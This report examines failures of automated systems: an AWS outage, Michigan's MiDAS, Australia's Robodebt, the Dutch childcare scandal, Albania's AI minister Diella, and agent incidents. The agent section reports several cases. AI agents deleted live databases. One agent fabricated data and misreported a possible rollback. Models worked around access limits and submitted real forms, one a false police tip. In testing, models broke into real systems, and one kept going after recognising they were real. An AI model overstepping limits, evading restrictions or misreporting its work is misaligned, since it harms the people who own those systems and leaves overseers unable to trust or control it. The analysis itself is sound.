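Rule-based automation can fail badly too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many of its own services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Other computers find that database through DNS, the internet's address directory. Rule-based programs keep hundreds of thousands of directory entries up to date, because machines are added and removed too quickly for people to update the entries by hand.

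AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how these programs deleted the database's address. One program, the Planner, regularly made a new plan listing the machines the address should lead to. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. Each Enactor checked once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in use.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked, the Planner issued many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the latest of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it was still relying on its earlier check. The faster Enactor had begun its routine deletion of outdated plans, and it deleted the old plan that had just come into force, so the address no longer pointed to any server. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that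 stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the address after about two and a half hours. During the outage, the automated system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts expired before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively.

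Later that morning, an automatic health check began taking working equipment out of service because new machines failed the check when it ran before their network settings had arrived. Engineers had to switch off the automatic response to these checks to bring the equipment back. Most services recovered about fourteen and a half hours after the first fault. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them.

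The system had three Enactors for resilience, but the fault arose because two of them were working at the same time. Each followed its rules correctly, but the rules contained a mistake that only an unlikely combination of delays exposed. An agent could easily make the same kind of error if it checked that a valve was closed, spent ten minutes on other work and then acted on the old reading.

The outage also shows how much availability depends on repair. AWS engineers were working on the problem within the hour and could switch off programs that were making it worse. If nobody had been on call, the address would have stayed empty indefinitely.

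### What a general agent lacks

The cooling controllers have a narrow range of actions. Luo and colleagues could list all 12 settings and put limits on each. An agent with a command line can take an unlimited number of actions, including ones its designers never considered, and agents have damaged live systems this way. Its owner can narrow that range by giving it only a few tools, and a runtime guard can block actions that would break a limit. But every restriction removes some of the flexibility that makes a general agent useful, and writing the limits took a lot of expert work even for a chiller.

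Fast feedback is harder to provide. A cooling plant's energy meter and thermometers show a poor choice within minutes or hours, and the controller has 288 chances a day to do better. An agent that decides which water main to replace may wait years to learn whether it chose well. It will also face that exact choice only once, so its failure rate can't be calculated from millions of similar cases, as Waymo's can from millions of similar miles.

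Google could fall back on rules because it already had a working rule-based controller. Many of the jobs people want agents to do have no such substitute, which is why they want an agent. The only fallback may then be to stop the work, which is safe for a report that can wait a few days but not for a hospital's power supply.

An AI agent can call a person for help as easily as a Waymo car can, provided it recognises that it needs help. Rabanser and colleagues found that even recent models often fail to state lower confidence on the tasks they get wrong. A company that runs thousands of copies of one agent would also need enough staff to respond if all the copies needed help with the same problem at once.

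An agent could get some of these protections by working through an existing controller. For example, it might choose a building's target temperature while the local control system enforces the limits and takes over if the agent stops responding. Most of the agent's mistakes would then cost money instead of damaging equipment. This works only where engineers have already built a dependable controller, and it does not prevent bad decisions within the limits, such as cooling an empty office all summer.

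## The record of automated decisions in government

When software decides who owes the state money, the main danger is again that it makes bad decisions within its permitted limits. Official inquiries have examined three such cases, in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. The Michigan and Australian systems were rule-based, the Dutch one learned from data, and none used a language model. Governments seldom order inquiries into systems that work, so these cases are better evidence of how a high error rate can last for years than of how often automated decisions go wrong in general.

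### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The state wanted better service, more accurate data and lower running costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that MiDAS cost $47 million and that officials meant it to run without human intervention.

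The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan has described how MiDAS worked. The system searched a claimant's records for discrepancies, flagged them and generated a questionnaire. It then used logic trees (branching sets of written rules) to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud. If it found fraud, it began collecting the money by seizing tax refunds and part of the person's wages. Failing to return the questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. The agency added penalties of up to four times the original amount.

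Some of the discrepancies were false. MiDAS took a person's income for a quarter and spread it evenly across the weeks, according to an earlier ruling in the same dispute, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight weeks on unemployment benefits.

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, a 2022 Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes what happened to two claimants. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had reviewed his evidence. That September it concluded that he had been eligible. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency sent them to an online account that he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency seized his refunds too, and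 at first rejected his appeal as late. Both men eventually got their money back.

The state's Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. Some of the other 92% of fraud cases went back to the agency for reconsideration, so that figure is not an error rate. The better-known 93% figure comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December.

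*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the agency's final, much larger review. Staff re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and staff reversed 85% of those. An investigator had also been involved in the other 22,589, and staff reversed 44% of those. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and began refunding $20.8 million.

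In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, when the person had not meant to cheat. The finding of intent justified the penalties, but an unreturned form is very poor evidence of intent.

In July 2022, almost seven years after Bauserman filed the case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for the loss of their right to a fair hearing. In December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency still planned to replace its "antiquated" computer system (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

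### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. Its debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for benefit overpayments as far back as 2010–11. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the department sent a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*.

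The scheme used income averaging to compare an annual figure with fortnightly ones. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$150 a fortnight. A student works for half the year at A$1,500 a fortnight, then stops and claims the benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives A$750 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have been overpaid by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights and receives a bill for A$3,900 but actually owes nothing.

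Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year, which many people on benefits do not have. Whiteford also found that averaging contradicted policies governments had followed since the 1980s, so officials could have discovered the problem without a computer test.

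According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is roughly A$4,000 each. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 after hearing 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission's summary concludes that the department's use of averaging was both inaccurate and unlawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

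Holmes had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that the many other ways the scheme failed the public were more startling.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch system differed from both of these because it learned from data and did not make the final decision. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of inaccuracy. Officials then investigated the applicants it selected. Official reports found that one of the self-learning algorithms used for this selection treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

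During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority falsely demanded repayments from tens of thousands of parents, often thousands of euros each. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, parents on a separate blacklist also received higher risk scores. A parliamentary report found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. The government resigned in 2021.

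The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority's handling of applicants' second nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the tax authority should have deleted this information in 2014 but still held it for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

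Systems that learn from data carry a risk that the Australian formula did not. If officials investigate foreign applicants more often, they will find more of the mistakes those applicants make. A model that learns from the results will then rate foreign applicants as riskier, leading to more investigations of them, even if everyone makes mistakes at the same rate. Deleting nationality from the inputs may not stop this because, as Amnesty International points out, a neutral-looking detail such as a postcode can stand in for nationality.

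### How the errors lasted for years

Each scheme put much of the burden of proof on the citizen. In Michigan, failing to respond counted as fraud, even if the letter had gone to an account that nobody opened. Australians who wanted to disprove an averaged income figure needed records for each fortnight, possibly from five years earlier. People who have just lost a job or moved several times are the least likely to have such records. An agency cannot tell from an unanswered notice whether the debt is real.

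Appeals were also slow, and Michigan's backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Most people never appealed. The final review counted only 4,955 fraud cases that had gone through appeals, about 7% of the total, and it reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had contested. Appeals correct individual decisions, but they are a very poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. Even if every appeal had succeeded, an agency that counted successful appeals as its errors would have reported an error rate of 7%.

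Successful appeals did not stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the lower level of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could keep losing cases and still use income averaging for everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

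Dutch parents fared worse in court, where the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the tax authority's position when some of them sued. Aleid Wolfsen, head of the data protection authority, called the seriousness of these rulings unprecedented, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The rulings would have reassured an official who checked them for signs of error.

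Outside watchdogs did not make up for weak appeals. The Australian commission criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A pattern of mistakes was also harder for the people affected to see than a driverless car stopped in the wrong place, because a claimant sees only one letter and may assume that the mistake affects only them.

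In Michigan, a routine check of a small random sample would have exposed the problem early, because the later review would have reversed eight or nine of every ten fraud findings that the computer made alone. But the checker would have had to ask whether the claimant had committed fraud. Someone who asked only whether MiDAS had followed its rules would have approved nearly everything, because the rules required a finding of fraud when a form was not returned.

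The Australian department had another reason not to look for errors. The government had introduced Robodebt as a budget measure to recover money, and a false debt that someone paid brought in as much as a real one. If officials judge a system by the amount it collects, payments on false debts make it appear more successful.

The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority complained in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed", DutchNews.nl reported in *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). A Dutch commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026, NL Times reported.

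### Faults of software and faults of policy

Robodebt's software did the arithmetic correctly, but its method of averaging each person's annual income was unlawful. Careful clerks using the same method by hand would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. Automation made it easy to apply the method to an average of nearly 8,000 people a month, and removed the official who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense.

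In Michigan, the software's faults are harder to separate from the agency's rules. The system used a bad formula that spread income over a quarter, and it sent notices to unused accounts. But the federal district court found in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that the agency had applied the same logic trees to the plaintiffs whether or not the computer had handled the whole case. Staff who had to find fraud whenever a form was missing would have accused the same people. Someone with authority would still have had to change that rule even if better software had delivered the notices.

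In the Dutch case, the risk model helped determine who came under suspicion, and the tax authority's rules and conduct determined what happened next. People also chose to use nationality as an input to the model. An unbiased model would have spread the investigations more fairly, but a false demand for thousands of euros would have been just as harmful to the family that received it.

More capable AI would not necessarily have prevented any of this. An agent might notice that a student who reports no income for six months has probably stopped working. But researchers often count it as a success when an agent follows its instructions under pressure. Menon and colleagues did so when agents in a simulated emergency room put insured patients first, as instructed. An agent reliable in this sense would keep averaging incomes. An agent free to ignore the formula might spare the student, but it might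 also disregard a lawful rule it considered harsh.

### What Albania's AI minister decides

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a minister and promised public tenders free of corruption. BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM* explains that the appointment was symbolic, because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged 18 or over. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's online portal, e-Albania. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

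Diella does not award contracts. Rama has said the government is not delegating final decisions to it, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). An analyst told Kosovo Online, in *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet*, that officials sign the decisions. The German broadcaster DW says Diella is still a chatbot and quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who sees no public evidence that it makes decisions autonomously. Diella nevertheless won a prize for government innovation at a summit in Dubai in February 2026.

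A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished, as ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports. Presenting a new model of public procurement, Rama said that the government was ready to begin building the electronic system for it. In the speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, he set out what Diella is supposed to do:

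- assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect documents
- oversee the writing of technical specifications and the calculation of spending limits
- oversee the examination and evaluation of bids

The government's summary of the speech adds that humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by next autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. According to a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), she promised to do so this autumn, but Rama's speech makes the later date more likely.

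There are therefore no tender results to assess. Rama has credited Diella with processing over a million requests on e-Albania, but that count does not show how many it handled correctly. The government says Diella's decisions will be open to audit but has yet to explain fully how it will oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

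The government has also not named a person who would be legally responsible if Diella made a mistake. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Leaving the final signature to an official may settle the question formally, but an official who signs hundreds of recommendations may not examine them closely or catch their errors.

Albania's plans for AI go beyond procurement. Rama intends to rely heavily on it to finish negotiations for European Union membership by the end of 2027, according to EUISS, the EU's security studies institute. This plan is not yet evidence of what AI can do in government.

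### The case for automation

Supporters of automation expect faster decisions, equal treatment and less bribery. Speed is the easiest to show. Software can process forms faster than clerks, and Michigan's MiDAS system generated tens of thousands of fraud findings in under two years. Whether this saves money depends on how many decisions officials later have to undo, and Michigan had to review more than 60,000.

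Human decisions also go wrong, so it is unfair to compare automated systems with perfection. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had promised to have employees double-check MiDAS's findings, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions they reviewed. People usually appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and hearings bring out new facts, so the agency's overall error rate was probably lower. Still, returning to human decisions would not have eliminated errors.

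Rule-based software treats identical files identically, whoever the applicant is. Language-model agents cannot yet be relied on to do this, since many perform differently when researchers merely reword a request. But applying the same rule to every file can still affect people unequally. Income averaging, for example, harmed only people whose earnings varied, not those with a steady wage. Another advantage of a written rule is that an agency can trace everyone it affected. Michigan could reopen every fraud finding from the period because the computer had recorded them all, whereas an individual clerk's prejudice may leave no record.

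Albanians can now apply online for services that once involved bribing an official for a quick document or appointment, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI" anticorupție*. This reduces the opportunity for bribery by removing the official from the transaction, which an ordinary web form can do without AI.

Rama also says that the share of procedures in which the government negotiated a contract without publishing a notice fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If these official figures are right, procurement became more competitive before Diella was involved.

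Tenders that look competitive on paper can still be corrupt. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The investigation continues, and the suspect contracts do not include Diella's own development. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Software that scored every bid impartially would not prevent such coercion, and if a bidder withdrew an appeal under threat, its records would make it look as if he had accepted the result.

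## Reported failures of AI agents in use

Courts and inquiries could use official records to reconstruct what went wrong in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. When a language-model agent fails in use, the public usually learns of it from a customer's post, a company's statement or a news report, and these accounts often differ on who was at fault. The best-documented failures involve coding agents with access to live computer systems and test agents that reached real websites. None of these agents ran a water supply or a benefits office, but they too could change real systems without a person approving the step.

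### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was working with a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his production database, which held live records. He had ordered a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it rated the damage at 95 out of 100 and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A model generates such an explanation after the event, in the same way as any other answer, so the remark is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

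The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin was able to recover the data, Fortune (2025) reports. The agent had also made up data to cover its error, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that an agent doing development work should never have been able to delete production data. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

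According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI coding agent deleted the live data and recent backups of PocketOS, a start-up, on 24 April 2026. PocketOS's software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It came across an access key with much wider powers than PocketOS realised, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data and backups at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

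The founder, Jer Crane, writes that the deletion took one command and nine seconds. The company was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The company resorted to a three-month-old backup, so its customers were missing recent bookings over a weekend. Railway later restored the missing data from copies it kept elsewhere, as Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports.

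Crane blames both the agent and Railway, whose system did not ask for confirmation, did not confine the key to the test environment, and erased the backups along with the data. Most of the published details come from Crane, who had lost data through his suppliers. Others come from the agent, which wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about the details from the agent.

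### An interruption at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, and the system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by The Decoder. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, a senior AWS employee described at least two such outages within a few months and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

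Amazon disputes this account. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It attributes the fault to a misconfigured role, the set of permissions the engineer was working under. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, and that this engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argues that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent made this error, even if a person could have made it too.

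Both sides may be right about the facts. Broad permissions explain how the agent could delete a live system, but not why it did. Amazon's comparison with other tools has some merit, since rule-based programs at AWS had erased a database's address two months earlier and done far more harm. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, although The Stack points out that it did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to agents.

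A service that stops for 13 hours once a year is available 99.85% of the time. That is good enough for a tool that reports spending, but a pumping station with the same record could leave a district without water for half a day.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and the company's own work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing restrictions on data, and bypassing limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

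Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5, while working for an Anthropic researcher, queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. An unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it went to the government's site and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

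Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip without having met an obstacle. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

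Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Knowingly giving the police false information is an offence in Pennsylvania, but Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the law refers to "a person". The law may therefore not cover a tip that a model wrote and no employee knew about.

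The delay matters for unsupervised operation because the error set off no alarm at either end. Lemkin could see that his database was gone, but a plausible false statement in a police file, a maintenance log or a benefits record looks like the other entries.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing the training environments that encouraged Claude to get round restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, its new safeguards blocked every reported case. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew about those cases and the next one may look different.

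### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

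The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it found evidence that the system it had entered was real.

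Anthropic takes this as a hint that more advanced models behave better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because people had given the models false information. That view seems fair for the early part of each run, but is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had worked out the truth.

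An infrastructure agent trained and tested on thousands of simulated plants could mistake a real alarm for a simulated one.

### Faults of the model and faults of the deployment

Most of the incidents involve more than one kind of failure, and in most of them both the model and the people who deployed it did something wrong.

| Failure | Cases | Fault of the model | Fault of the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
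| Acting beyond the task | Replit, PocketOS | Changed live data during a freeze or a test job | Test work could reach live data |
| Working around an obstacle | PocketOS, university server, paid data, practice form | Did not stop or ask when blocked | Some tasks were unclear or impossible |
| Misjudging what is real | Cybersecurity tests, police tip | Explained away or overlooked signs that a system was real | Gave false or incomplete instructions and left the internet open |
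| False reporting | Replit, police tip | Made statements without evidence | Nothing checked a statement before it went out |
| Excessive permissions | Replit, PocketOS, Amazon | None | Keys and roles allowed the deletion of live systems |

Excessive permissions are the easiest of these to correct, and several of the companies' remedies restrict access. For example, Replit separated its databases, and Anthropic cut off internet access. These restrictions work regardless of how the model behaves. Retraining a model not to work around obstacles is harder, because persistence also makes an agent useful. An agent should try another route when a web page fails to load, but not another access key when its own is refused, and the two situations can be hard to distinguish during a task.

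Blame for the broken code freeze at Replit is harder to assign. Lemkin gave a clear order, so ignoring it looks like the model's fault. However, laboratory studies have shown that agents can lose a standing instruction when software summarises their context. If that happened here, the software's designers would share the blame. Only the full record of the session could show whether the order was still in the model's context when it acted.

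The models also differ in age. Whatever model ran Replit's agent in July 2025 is long out of date, and its successors may well respect a code freeze more reliably. But Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026, still worked around obstacles in Anthropic's October cases, though the consequences were milder than a deleted database.

### The argument that this is ordinary negligence

Some observers see nothing new in these failures. In a headline, The Stack blamed the Replit deletion on the user, a "vibe coding" chief executive, meaning one who builds software by telling an AI what they want. Amazon defended Kiro with a similar argument. Engineers have long known to keep test systems separate from live ones, give each key only the permissions it needs, store backups elsewhere and require confirmation before large deletions. Between them, PocketOS and Railway had neglected several of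 these precautions, and a careless employee or a faulty script could have done the same damage.

This argument explains the size of the damage better than it explains why the agents acted as they did. A contractor who found a master key while testing a copy of the booking system would normally ask before using it, and most people would not need a rule against inventing a witness statement in a murder case. Companies rely on their staff to have this kind of judgment because they cannot write down every prohibition in advance.

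The argument also applies poorly to infrastructure. A coding agent rarely needs to be able to delete a production database, so removing that ability barely limits its work. But an agent that runs a power grid must be able to disconnect lines, so access control could not stop it from disconnecting the wrong one.

Both sides in these disputes have an interest in where the blame falls. Amazon develops Kiro and has pushed its engineers to use it, so it benefits if customers see the outage as a user's mistake. Blaming the agent benefits a customer who gave it too much access.

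### How often agents fail, and who reports it

None of the accounts of Replit, PocketOS or Kiro includes the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. A single well-documented deletion of a live database is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand sessions, at which no company should give a coding agent access to one, or one in a hundred million, at which the agent may be safer than the engineers it replaces.

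Anthropic's October disclosure has the same gap. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected.

Few reports of agent failures give the total number of runs, but Anthropic's cybersecurity review does. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. This is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the tests asked the models to attack something and ran without the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR to examine. It then scanned about 481 million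 transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The incident rate depends greatly on what is counted. The first search found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 runs, while the second found four, or one for every 120 million transcripts. Most of that difference arose because the second search included many transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because Claude behaved differently. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. To get a usable rate, an operator would have to count the occasions on which the agent could have done the harm in question.

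Companies also decide much of what the public hears. Unnamed sources revealed the Kiro interruption about two months after it happened. Anthropic published its October cases voluntarily, but withheld the names of most of the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It could reach two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. According to Mint, an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. A spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission has said that disclosure is "not optional".

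Anthropic appears in most of the cases here partly because it searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds. A developer that never searches will look better, so the list cannot be used to rank companies. Dramatic failures, such as a deleted database, are also overrepresented because small recurring errors, such as a slightly wrong figure entered in a spreadsheet every week, are reported less often.

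Incident databases repeat errors from their sources. The OECD's machine-written entry on Replit refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back, so a researcher who counted permanent losses from such entries would get the wrong total. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) repeats a trivial error from a news story, which dates the PocketOS deletion to Friday, 25 April 2026, although that day was a Saturday.

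### The US outages of November 2026

People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November 2026, and the next day a fault in air traffic communications led the FAA to halt departures across the United States. Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had outages within days. One technology company's head told the newspaper that coincidence was statistically improbable and that the systems might share a dependency such as AI. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, repeated an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs able to rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* reports that he offered no technical evidence.

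Investigators traced the two largest failures to ordinary faults. Microsoft found a software defect in its gateway servers that had gone unnoticed since July. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, a routine transfer of Teams traffic increased the load while about 14% of server capacity was already out of service for another reason. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, until more than 80% had failed. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had played any part.

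A fault at the FAA disrupted 17 of the 22 US regional control centres, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, a technician from the contractor L3Harris installed a new router at a radio site in Arkansas without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was defective, which set off a flood of traffic through a backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable.

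AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies have to patch many systems at once, which puts them under strain. Specialists told The Guardian something similar, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). If they are right, AI can make infrastructure less reliable without controlling any of it. But this explanation doesn't fit the FAA's failure well, because the contractor was replacing old telecommunications equipment in a planned upgrade.

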